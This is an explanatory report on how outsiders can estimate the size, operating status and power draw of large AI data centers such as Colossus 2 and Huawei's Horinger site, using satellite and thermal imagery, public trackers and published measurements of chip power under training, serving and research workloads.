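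The difference between a site's equipment and its energy use is also clear in a study of 403 large US data centers by Gianluca Guidi, Francesca Dominici and colleagues, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. The researchers used satellite images to compile the list of sites, according to Brownstein's press release for Harvard's school of public health. They then estimated each site's electricity use under several assumptions about how hard it was running, which gave totals of between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of MWh) for May 2024 to April 2025.

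The estimated power draw averages 7.8 to 11.3 GW across the 403 sites, or about 19 to 28 MW per site. The high estimate is 46% above the low one, although both cover the same buildings. If power draw at every site had risen from the low estimate to the high one, the cooling equipment could have looked the same from above. The researchers could not separate AI from other computing at each site.

### What the images add at Horinger

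Satellite images are most useful in countries where filings and company statements are scarce. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, has opened in stages, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each stage mainly from images. The first building was running by June 2025, when some of its cooling tower fans were moving. In March 2026, water vapour hung above some of its towers but not above those of a second building. That building still had a crane over it, and Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully operational. Epoch AI added it in May, when its fans were moving and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August, bringing the estimated total to 170 MW of IT power.

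In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate report on the site. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the report puts the capacity of four buildings, three of them already in operation, at 286 MW. The substation and backup generators have similar capacities, at 304 MW and 230 MW respectively.

On its page for the site, Epoch AI projects only 216 MW once the fourth building opens. The difference from 286 MW seems to come from empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the share of racks reportedly in use in the area, which would reduce 286 MW to 217 MW. An analyst with only the images would have missed this correction, because cooling towers look the same whether the racks they cool are full or partly empty.

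The estimate of computing capacity depends even more on information from elsewhere. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. Its estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, which together equal about 81,000 H100s. With 170 MW of IT power, Horinger would use 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center. Horinger therefore has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity, a comparison made in the summary on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Assuming the wrong type of chip could make an estimate of computing capacity wrong by a factor of 2.5, even if the power figure were exact.

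### Is Colossus 2 a 946 MW or a 1.8 GW site?

Two public trackers give very different figures for Colossus 2, one of the most closely watched data centers in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists it at about 946 MW in both September and November 2026, while Cleanview listed 1.8 GW of "active power" in November. The research firm SemiAnalysis also has a data center model that uses satellite images, but it sells the results to companies, so the public can't use them to resolve the difference.

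Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases its estimate of the site's IT power mainly on the prospectus that SpaceX, the operator's parent company, filed before offering shares to the public. The prospectus lists server power added in three stages of about 210 MW, 220 MW and over 400 MW, for a total of at least 830 MW. Multiplying by 1.14 to include other IT equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch AI uses satellite images to check whether SpaceX had completed the last stage by June 2026. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both are a little below the estimate but well within the method's error. They suggest that the site was ready for the last batch of chips, but the images can't show whether the chips were installed, because they are indoors.

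Cleanview's figure for Colossus 2 probably measures generating capacity rather than IT power, because the site has no utility power and runs entirely on gas turbines. In *Colossus 1 & 2*, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in images from mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW. If Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4 holds for the site, 946 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,320 MW for the whole site, almost the same as the turbines could supply.

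| Source | Figure | What it counts | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 946 MW | IT power capacity | June 2026 |
| Converted from Epoch AI's figure | about 1,320 MW | Whole-site capacity at a peak PUE of 1.4 | June 2026 |
| Cleanview | about 1,300 MW | Turbine capacity | May 2026 |
| Cleanview | 1,800 MW | "Active power" | November 2026 |

The difference between IT power and whole-site power therefore accounts for about 380 of the 850 MW that separate the trackers. Much of the remaining 480 MW may come from the trackers' different dates. The latest sharp image on Epoch AI's page is from 23 June, and SpaceX had been adding turbines quickly. Cleanview counted 19 temporary turbines, totaling about 500 MW, that arrived between March and May alone. Another 500 MW added by November would account for the remaining difference.

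Even then, 1.8 GW of turbines would not show that the site used 1.8 GW. Operators need spare generators, and new turbines may arrive before the chips they are meant to power. The Cleanview newsletter that gives the figure does not define "active power". It also gives 300 MW for the first Colossus data center, while Cleanview's detailed page gives about 500 MW, with 300 MW from the grid and almost 200 MW from turbines.

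These choices affect which site counts as the world's largest. In Epoch AI's November ranking by IT power, Colossus 2 is second to Amazon's New Carlisle site, but according to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had already overtaken New Carlisle.

The date of an estimate matters because the largest sites are growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3 times a year. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which explains most of the difference. If the power trend holds, a five-month-old figure for the record would be too low by a factor of 1.4, as much as the typical error of the fan-based model.

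Forecasts of site power can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total site power in February 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI's later figures imply about 690 MW in early April and 1,320 MW in mid-June, so the site passed 1 GW between those dates. A delay of a few months is small for a project of this size, but it would be enough to confuse an observer trying to match a jump in a lab's progress to the arrival of new chips.

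### How much do the trackers miss?

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing, leaving out about 85%. The underlying numbers support this, since the 13 US sites then in the database had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Some press reports reversed the estimate. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, writes that 15% is the hidden part, while 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's explanation correctly.

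Coverage has improved a lot since then. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Epoch calculates this share by comparing its estimate of the chips at the sites in its database with estimates of total chip sales, so errors in either estimate affect the result. Even at 78% coverage, more than a fifth of the world's AI computing would be outside the database.

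The data centers missing from Epoch AI's database are unlikely to be a random sample. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, and it warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Some of these are in ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. The database also concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and is more complete in the United States than elsewhere. These gaps seriously limit any search for a research loop on existing hardware, because a lab could run its research agents in an older or smaller building that no tracker covers.

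A "site" in the database can also include more than one building. Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same operator or hardware owner and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them, so a site's power figure doesn't show that all its chips can work together on one job.

### Who uses the chips?

The user of a site is often harder to identify than its size. AI labs rent much of their computing from other companies, and the parties often keep secret which site a contract covers. At Eagle Mountain, the developer QTS is building a data center that should reach 304 MW of IT power in 2027, more than twice the size of Meta's own data center there. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* lists Meta as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. In China, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site with about 1.5 times Horinger's computing capacity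 and says the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

Even a known list of users may not show how much power each one uses. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, which was due to start there in June 2026. Its page doesn't break down the power between them. According to Cleanview, Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at the two Colossus sites. The payment shows that the arrangement is very large, but because it covers both sites, it doesn't show how many of the chips Anthropic uses are at Colossus 2.

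Renting also makes it harder to interpret any single site. Anthropic could serve customers from Colossus 2 and use the chips this frees elsewhere for research. The research would then expand at a site with no new construction. Either party can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so another lab could take over the same chips within a few months, with no new fans at the site.

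## Can thermal satellites show how hard a data center is working?

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove about as fast as it produces it, so measuring that heat would be almost as good as reading the electricity meter. Thermal satellites don't measure most of it, because their cameras record the infrared radiation that roofs, pipes and machines give off, and only a tiny part of a data center's heat leaves in that form.

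### Where the heat goes

Most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or water vapour. A site that rejects 100 MW has to move about 8,500 cubic metres of air a second if its coolers warm the air by 10°C, or evaporate about 42 litres of water a second. Thermal cameras use wavelengths to which clear air is almost transparent, so that they can record the ground. Air that lets infrared through also gives off very little of it, so the warm air hardly appears in the image. The image shows the equipment around it instead, such as fan housings, grilles and pipes.

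When a surface warms slightly, the extra radiation from each square metre is approximately:

ΔM = 4σT³ΔT

Here T is the surface's original temperature in kelvins, ΔT is the increase, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The formula assumes an ideal radiator. For a surface at 300 K (27°C) that warms by 10 K, it gives about 61 W per square metre. If the site has 10,000 square metres of cooling equipment and all of it warms by 10 K, the site radiates about 0.6 MW more, which is 0.6% of the 100 MW of heat it rejects.

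To convert the image to megawatts, an analyst would have to know how the 0.6% relates to the rest, and that relation changes. If the load doubles and the fans move twice as much air, the air leaves no warmer than before, and the equipment could look the same from orbit. Sunlight and wind also change a surface's temperature, even when the load is constant.

The image therefore shows a by-product of the load, so an analyst needs to calibrate it with images of the same site at known loads and in different weather. Outsiders seldom know the load, but a complete outage would provide an image at close to zero load. Abilene had outages lasting days in its first winter, though an analyst would have needed a clear image from one of those days.

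### From half-kilometre pixels to 3.5 metres

Several public instruments measure surface temperature, but none has pixels small enough to separate one cooling unit from the next. The best known is on the American Landsat satellites, and another, ECOSTRESS, is on the International Space Station. MODIS, on two NASA satellites, covers the Earth more often than Landsat but in much less detail. The British company SatVu sells much sharper images from its satellite, HotSat-2.

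| Instrument | Pixel width | Pixel area | Time between images of one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 500 m to 1 km | 250,000 m² or more | A day or less |
| Landsat 8 | 100 m | 10,000 m² | 16 days |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 4,900 m² | About 4 days |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | About 12 m² | Depends on customers' orders |

The Landsat figures come from *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates city temperatures, and the ECOSTRESS figures from *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, told The National (2026) that its cameras are 30 times more powerful than those of Landsat and the European Copernicus programme: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The factor of 30 matches the ratio of Landsat's pixel width to SatVu's.

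A cooling unit that measures 3 by 12 metres and is 10 K warmer than the roof around it would cover about three of SatVu's pixels and should stand out clearly. In a Landsat pixel, the same unit would fill 0.36% of the area and raise the average temperature by less than 0.04 K. NASA required Landsat 8's thermal sensor to distinguish surfaces 0.4 K apart, so the sensor would miss a single unit. Fifty units in one pixel would raise the average by about 1.8 K, which the sensor could detect easily, but sunshine on a new roof could cause the same increase.

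The sensor is also much better at distinguishing two temperatures than at measuring either one accurately. *HeatMat* compared its simulation of a district of Detroit with a Landsat image from the same time on 27 July 2024. The warm and cool areas matched well, but the absolute temperatures were shifted. The study attributes this to the Landsat image, which had no correction for the atmosphere or for emissivity, a measure of how well a surface radiates compared with an ideal radiator. At Landsat's wavelengths, a 5% error in emissivity can shift the estimated temperature by about 3 K. Much of this error cancels if an analyst compares a roof only with itself on other dates, so a series of images is far more useful than a single one.

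A clear night is the best time to look for heat from machines. During the day, the sun heats roofs and car parks well above air temperature, while at night the difference is much smaller. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, used mid-wave infrared, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). In daylight, this kind of camera also picks up some reflected sunlight.

Thermal cameras can work at night, but cloud blocks all of these instruments because thermal infrared doesn't pass through it. If half of Landsat 8's passes over a site were cloudy, an analyst would get about one usable image a month. SatVu's marketing misleadingly promises oversight that "works 24/7, regardless of weather" (*Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, 2026).

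HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*, and entered commercial service on 29 June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatVu plans a fleet of eight satellites and hopes eventually to photograph a site up to 20 times a day, far more often than a single satellite can.

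### The Rockdale image and the Atlanta image

SatVu's main evidence about data centers is one image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, released in December 2025. SatVu (2025) describes distinct heat patterns across rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and concludes that they show which parts of the site are active or dormant. It doesn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms.

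Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from HotSat-1. That satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to the satellite directory eoPortal, so the image was about two years old when SatVu presented it as evidence of "near-real-time activity". SatVu still had no working satellite in orbit in January 2026, when it told investors that its satellites flag a data center's opening, "often" days or weeks before the public announcement. SatVu was describing a planned service, although it used the present tense.

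SatVu's claim that the image separates active from dormant equipment is plausible, because warm machines next to cold ones of the same type are hard to explain in any other way. SatVu also claims that thermal images show how energy use shifts over time, but supporting that takes more than one image. Its article on the Rockdale image gives no estimate in megawatts, no temperature accuracy and no comparison with the mine's metered load. SatVu also says that thermal signatures shift with workload, grid demand and efficiency, so an analyst who saw a change would still have to work out which of the three had caused it.

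A bitcoin mine would be a good place to test the method. Miners often switch machines off when electricity is expensive, so a site's load can change a lot within a day while its buildings stay the same. With the owner's meter readings and a few dozen images, SatVu could measure how closely temperature follows load.

HotSat-2 has since provided a more convincing demonstration at an oil refinery. According to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026), the satellite photographed Cuba's Hermanos Díaz refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This supports the claim that thermal images can show activity before it is officially announced. But refineries have furnaces and flares at hundreds of degrees, while a data center's cooling equipment may be only ten or twenty degrees warmer than the air.

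Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried the same idea with free satellite images. Their work appears in a poster from HAQAST, a NASA team that applies satellite data to air quality and health. In Landsat 8 thermal data from January to June 2022, they found that a QTS data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than the surrounding infrastructure. They take this as a sign of excess heat from the site, which is possible, but a large roof is often warmer than its surroundings even if the building is empty. A nearby warehouse of similar size and colour would have been a useful comparison. Changes over time would be a better test of server heat, but Friedland and Holloway left those to future work.

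### Do data centers warm the land for miles around?

In March 2026, a preprint appeared to show that even MODIS could detect the heat of data centers. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, examined surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 at thousands of data centers outside dense cities. After removing seasonal effects and outliers, they had 6,733 data points. For each site, they compared the month in which it opened with the average of the k months before:

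Δ = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) / k

The average temperature increase was 2.07°C with a five-year baseline. It changed little with other baselines, from 2.03°C for one year to 2.12°C for ten, so gradual warming of the region can't explain much of it. Individual increases ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C, and the average was still 1°C 4.5 kilometres away. If server heat were the cause, anyone could use free data to tell when a data center had started operating.

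In the preprint, Marinoni and colleagues assume this cause without testing it. Building a data center also replaces grass with roofs and car parks, which get much hotter in the sun. They did not control for this, for instance by comparing data centers with new warehouses. Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute, a German research organisation, said in The Financial Gazette's *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers* (2026) that the reported effects "seem very high".

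The most detailed criticism comes from the blogger Andy Masley. He assumes that roofs and roads are on average 20°C warmer than grass. A MODIS pixel in the processed data covers 250,000 square metres, so replacing grass with 25,000 square metres (about six acres) of roof and paving would raise the pixel's average temperature by 2°C. He considers six acres a normal size for a data center.

Masley then estimates how much a data center's waste heat could warm the ground around it. The land within 1.6 kilometres of the site, where the preprint reports an increase of about 1.5°C, covers about 8 million square metres. If all the heat from a 100 MW data center reached this land, it would supply 12.5 W per square metre. An outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 W per square metre for each degree it warms, so an increase of 1.5°C would take at least 15 W per square metre. Most of the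 heat rises and blows away. Masley estimates that 2–5% of it reaches the ground, enough to warm the land by a few hundredths of a degree.

That percentage is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Most of the sites in the preprint were around 10–20 MW, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organisation. Even if every watt from a 20 MW site reached the ground within 1.6 kilometres, the land would warm by only about 0.25°C. Hot machinery inside the central pixel wouldn't add much either. At the 100 MW site in the earlier example, 10,000 square metres of equipment 10 K warmer than before would raise the pixel's average by 0.4 K. If equipment area scales with power, the rise at a 20 MW site would be about 0.08 K.

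The critics have more trouble explaining the timing. The preprint's average temperature jumps in the month when the data centers opened, but builders replace the grass many months earlier. Masley first suggested that roofs and car parks come at the end of construction, then withdrew the point about roofs and called the jump "a deep mystery". Server heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years, while the average temperature stays flat after the first month. Opening dates in such databases are also uncertain, and errors of a few months should blur a real jump in an average of thousands of sites. The jump may therefore be an artefact of the data processing.

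Judge also concludes that roofs and car parks alone could explain the size of the increase. On this evidence, the preprint mostly measured buildings replacing vegetation, with some unexplained error in timing. Even if some of the warming did come from servers, the measurements would not help estimate load, because most of the increases seem to fall between 1.5°C and 2.4°C, a narrow range for data centers that differ widely in power.

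### On or off

HotSat-2 can probably tell an operating data center from an idle one on a clear night. The roof has lost most of its daytime heat by then, and working coolers and transformers should stand out from idle ones nearby. On a campus that opens in stages, the images could also show which buildings are running. Landsat might be able to show that a very large site is operating if an analyst could compare the site with an ordinary building nearby in images from before and after the opening.

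An image of warm equipment could still make a data center seem to have opened earlier than it did. Transformers produce some heat as soon as they have power, even if no servers are running, and operators test their cooling systems before they install all the chips. Repeated images would reduce the risk of mistaking a test for normal operation, as the second image of moving fans did at Eagle Mountain.

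### Half load or full load

Transformers are probably better than coolers for estimating load, because fans can keep a cooler's temperature steady, while the heat from a transformer's windings grows with the square of the load. If a transformer is 40 K warmer than the air at full load, and its temperature rise is proportional to this heat, it would be only 10 K warmer at half load. That 30 K difference should be easy to detect in a sharp image.

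Weather makes a transformer's temperature a less reliable sign of its load. A stronger breeze might raise a surface's heat loss from 10 to 15 W per square metre per degree. The transformer's temperature rise would then fall by a third, as if the load had dropped by 18%. Operators can also spread the same load over spare transformers, which leaves each one cooler. A large transformer takes hours to warm up or cool down, so its temperature reflects the load over the past few hours.

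Suppose that, after correcting for weather, an analyst could estimate the load from one image with a typical error of 15%. This is an assumption, but the effect of the breeze suggests it is plausible. As with the load of a grid zone, a change stands out if it exceeds three times the typical error divided by the square root of the number of clear images. With one image, that is 45% of the site's load, so a drop from full load to half load would just stand out. The analyst would also need a reference image taken when the load was known, or at least a long series of images in which the highest temperatures probably correspond to full load.

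Sites with their own power plants are easier to monitor. A gas turbine's exhaust is at several hundred degrees, so the hot stack should show up clearly even if the air coolers do not. Cleanview counted 59 turbines at Colossus 2 with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, or about 22 MW each. If a thermal image showed 40 of them running, the site would be generating at most about 880 MW. The true figure could be much lower, because operators often run turbines at part load. But the image would still give an upper limit on generation, which an image of the cooling equipment cannot do without calibration.

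### A change of a few per cent

Small changes in load are much harder to detect. If the transformer in the example carries 70% of its full load and the load then increases by 3%, the same calculation gives a surface warming of only about 1.2 K. A slightly weaker breeze could cause that much warming, and so could direct sunshine if the two images were taken at different times of day. For the coolers, the operator's settings can also cause errors, because some data centers raise the temperature of their coolant by a degree or two to save electricity.

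Averaging more images would reduce the error, but only slowly. With an error of 15% per image, detecting a 3% change takes 225 clear images, or more than four years at one a week. SatVu's planned 20 images a day could supply them in about three weeks if half were clear, but the errors would not be independent, because images taken a few hours apart share much the same weather. The analyst would have to correct for wind, sunshine and air temperature far more precisely than in the half-load case, and the operator would have to leave its cooling settings unchanged throughout.

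## Do training, serving and research draw different amounts of power?

An outsider with a perfect meter reading could detect a change in a lab's work only if that change also altered the site's power draw. On Nvidia's H100, the AI chip with the most published measurements, large training runs and heavily loaded serving both draw roughly 80–93% of the chip's maximum power, averaged over minutes or longer. Smaller research jobs often draw less, mainly because their chips spend more time waiting. A whole site's power draw depends much more on how many chips have work than on the kind of work they do.

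### What sets a chip's power draw

A chip's rated maximum, its thermal design power, is the heat its cooling must be able to remove continuously, which is 700 W for the H100. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested H100s at a US government laboratory. The chips drew 696 W in a stress test of dense arithmetic and 72.5 W, about 10% of the rated maximum, when idle.

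Most of the power between those two figures goes into switching transistors. This switching power is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the chip's voltage and f is its clock speed, and it also grows with the number of transistors that switch on each clock cycle. A slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed.

The number of transistors that switch depends largely on how much arithmetic the chip is doing. For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran almost 3,000 training jobs on six types of chip. Power rose in a straight line with the arithmetic rate when arithmetic was the limit on the job. A single line per chip type had an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples processed together) reduced the error to about 1%. Two training jobs with the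 same arithmetic rate can therefore draw noticeably different amounts of power.

Moving data takes power too. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H100's memory drew 100–110 W during matrix multiplication. Memory affects power draw even more when it is a bottleneck, because arithmetic units use less power while they wait for data. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, must perform about 206 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. Below that ratio, memory speed limits how fast the chip can compute.

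Published figures for idle power vary a lot, probably because "idle" covers several conditions. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) puts the H100's idle power at about 20% of its maximum, twice the government laboratory's figure. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses 43%, but as the low end of a curve for chips that are serving a model. A chip with a model loaded and ready to answer probably draws much more than one running no program.

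### How serving power depends on traffic

A language model answers a request in two phases. It processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time (decode). Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. Decode rereads the model's parameters from memory for every token, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

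Prefill draws much more power than decode. *The xPU-athalon* found that prefill drew 75–100% of the maximum on every type of chip it tested, while decode drew only 50–60% on the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. *RPU* (2026) measured 90% for prefill and 34% for decode on H100s handling 32 requests at a time. If a server spent a quarter of its time on prefill at 90% and the rest on decode at 55%, its chips would average about 64%.

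Heavier traffic raises the average power draw of serving. A server can generate tokens for many requests each time it reads the parameters, so it does more arithmetic per byte read. In *The 1/W Law*, an H100's draw rises along an S-shaped curve from 43% to 86% of the maximum as the number of simultaneous requests grows. Vercellino and colleagues found that the draw of a server with four H100s levelled off near 2.8 kW, or 80% of its rated 3.52 kW, at about 25 requests a second. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 405 serving runs in *LLM-PowerTrace* and saw the same levelling off. Once a chip reached its power limit, extra requests made customers wait longer but did not raise the draw.

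The results do not hold for every chip. Decode drew 80% of the maximum on AMD's MI300, and both phases drew 100% on a system from the chipmaker Cerebras. An observer would therefore need to know which chips a site uses to tell serving from training by average power.

### Training and reinforcement learning

The most detailed public figures for training come from Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how much power the H100 chips drew at each stage of the models' development. During pretraining, the main stage of training, the chips drew 620–649 W, or 89–93% of their maximum. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, drew 560–660 W. Preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, drew only 272–361 W.

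In reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates rollouts and another uses them to update the model. Morrison and colleagues put the power draw of the rollout chips at about 600 W each and that of the update chips at 130–220 W. The update chips drew less because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. A chip that draws 72.5 W for three-quarters of the time and 640 W for the rest averages about 214 W, so the waiting is enough to explain their low draw.

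The rollout figure is weaker evidence than the others. Dividing the published energy by the chip-hours gives 600 W for all four reinforcement learning runs, so 600 W looks like an assumed value applied to each. The value is still plausible because rollouts are inference with many simultaneous requests. It is 86% of the maximum, which matches the top of the serving curve in *The 1/W Law*. For both groups of chips together, the energy totals imply an average of 52–78% of the maximum, depending on the run.

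| Work on an H100 | Share of maximum power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No work | 10–20% | Vercellino and colleagues; *The xPU-athalon* |
| Prefill | about 90% | *RPU* |
| Decode | 34–60% | *RPU*; *The xPU-athalon* |
| Serving under heavy load | 80–86% | Vercellino and colleagues (whole server); *The 1/W Law* |
| Pretraining | 89–93% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80–94% | Morrison and colleagues |
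| Preference optimisation | 39–52% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, all chips | 52–78% | Calculated from Morrison and colleagues |

Pretraining and busy serving therefore differ in power draw by about 3 to 13 percentage points. The differences within training and within serving are both larger.

A lab can also change how much power the same job draws by adjusting the chips' clock speed. Nvidia's default settings keep the clock near its maximum even while a chip waits. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) lowered the clock during reinforcement learning and cut the energy used per training token by up to 28%. In that case the job ran only 0.4% slower, so the chips' power also fell by about 28%. A lab that adopted such settings would lower its draw by more than the difference between pretraining and busy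 serving.

Few measurements exist for the chips that labs are now installing. *The 1/W Law* reports that nobody had published power curves for serving on Nvidia's newer B200 by March 2026. It scales up the H100 curve instead, with an uncertainty of 20%, which is larger than the difference an observer would be looking for. Sharma and colleagues tested the GB200, which combines B200-generation chips with Nvidia's own processors. The representative settings they report saved 5–14% on the GB200, compared with 8–28% on the H100, so the newer chips may waste less power while waiting. The table leaves out the GB200 because these results are given as savings, which are not enough to place it there.

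### Where automated research fits

Automated research mixes the workloads in the table. The agents run on inference, and the experiments they start are mostly small training runs, reinforcement learning runs and tests of the resulting models.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how such experiments use a current chip, Nvidia's GB300. It asks agents to do six AI engineering tasks, such as pretraining a small model or building an inference engine, and records how many chips are in use during six runs of one agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Pretraining kept all four chips busy most of the time. Reinforcement learning used them in short bursts, and a task that involved writing software around a model barely used its single chip. These records show when the chips were active, but not how much power they drew.

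Even a chip that is always active may do much less arithmetic than it could. In the pretraining task, the five runs with well-optimised code reached 795–923 trillion operations per second on each chip, while five others reached 307–513 trillion. If the linear relation between arithmetic and power holds on the GB300, the less efficient runs drew considerably less power. Better agents might therefore increase the power draw of the experiments they run by writing faster code.

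The benchmark also allows a rough estimate of how computing divides between the agents and their experiments. Each agent's evaluation used around 350 GB300 hours, which would cost $1,750 at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour. Running GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $85, and running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost about $425. GPT-6.1 Sol would then account for about 5% of the total cost of its evaluation, and Opus 5.5 for about 20%. The agents' share of chip time is probably lower, because the companies' prices include a profit. However, the benchmark fixes the time and hardware for each task, so the split at a lab could easily be very different.

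Small training jobs seem to draw somewhat less power than busy serving. Vercellino and colleagues measured a fine-tuning job on Meta's Llama 2 language model and a training job for the image generator Stable Diffusion, then used the results to simulate a data center. Their yearly totals imply that a server running one of these jobs draws about 71% of its rated power on average, compared with 80% for a server that answers customers. If agents take up 5–20% of research computing and run at 80% of rated power, and experiments take up the rest and run at 71%, research averages 71–73%, about a tenth less than the same servers would draw while serving customers.

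This estimate could easily be off by as much as the gap itself. The Llama job processed one example per chip at a time and moved part of its data to ordinary processor memory, and both choices leave chips idle at times. A lab short of chips would probably configure its experiments more efficiently. But an experiment that stops often to test the model can draw very little power for part of its run. The Stable Diffusion job's draw varied between roughly 12 and 48 kW on 16 servers with a combined rating of about 56 kW.

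The Olmo 3 project offers a second estimate, because Morrison and colleagues counted everything that led up to the final training runs. Development, which includes experiments and failed runs, used 82.2% of the chip-hours but 80.9% of the chips' energy, so an average hour of development drew about 8% less power than an average hour of final training. Assuming that experiments drew as much power as the final run of the same stage gives almost the same gap, so the 8% may only reflect that development spent more of its hours in low-power stages. It is not good evidence that a small experiment draws less power than a large run of the same kind.

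### From chips to a whole site

The same simulations make it possible to compare the kind of work with utilisation, which here means the share of servers that have a job to run. If u is utilisation, a the draw of a working server and i the draw of an idle one, both as shares of its rated power, the site's IT power is:

IT power ÷ rated IT power = u × a + (1 − u) × i

An idle server drew about 12% of its rated power. The simulated year gave these averages:

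| Utilisation | Training and fine-tuning site | Serving site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% of rated power | 26% of rated power |
| 40% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% |

Changing the kind of work moves the result by two to seven percentage points, while raising utilisation from 20% to 80% moves it by 35 to 40 points. If automated research affects a site's average power, it may do so mainly by using idle chips. At the training site, raising utilisation from 60% to 80% would increase IT power by about 25%. But a lab may not have that many idle chips. In the simulation with 80% utilisation, three-quarters of the jobs already had to queue.

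Power draw peaked at 73% of the servers' rated power at the simulated training site and 80% at the simulated serving site. These percentages depend on the jobs in the simulation, and a site that did nothing but pretrain a large model would come closer to its limit. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centers by Patel and others, in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while serving left about 21%. This difference in peak power is larger than most of the differences in average power. The chips in a large training run raise and lower their power draw together, so the run's peak is high even when its average is not.

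Separate jobs draw more or less power at different times, so much of the variation cancels out. If 100 equally large, independent jobs each vary by 30% around their average, their total varies by about 3%. A site running thousands of small experiments could therefore have a steadier draw than any one of them. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) finds a similar effect when a site combines serving with batch jobs, which can wait.

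A change in the chips' power draw produces a smaller percentage change in the whole server's draw, because the server's other parts also use power. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) attributes over 60% of a server's energy during inference to its AI chips, and most of the rest to processors, memory and other parts. If chips make up 60% of a server's draw and the draw of the other parts stays constant, a 10% change in chip power changes the server's power by 6%.

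Cooling power depends on the weather as well as on the chips, and Vercellino and colleagues left it out of their simulations. Suppose a site needs 0.15 MW of cooling and other overhead per megawatt of IT power in winter, and 0.30 MW in summer. The site would then draw 13% more power in summer for the same computing, which is a bigger change than replacing all the serving in the earlier estimate with research.

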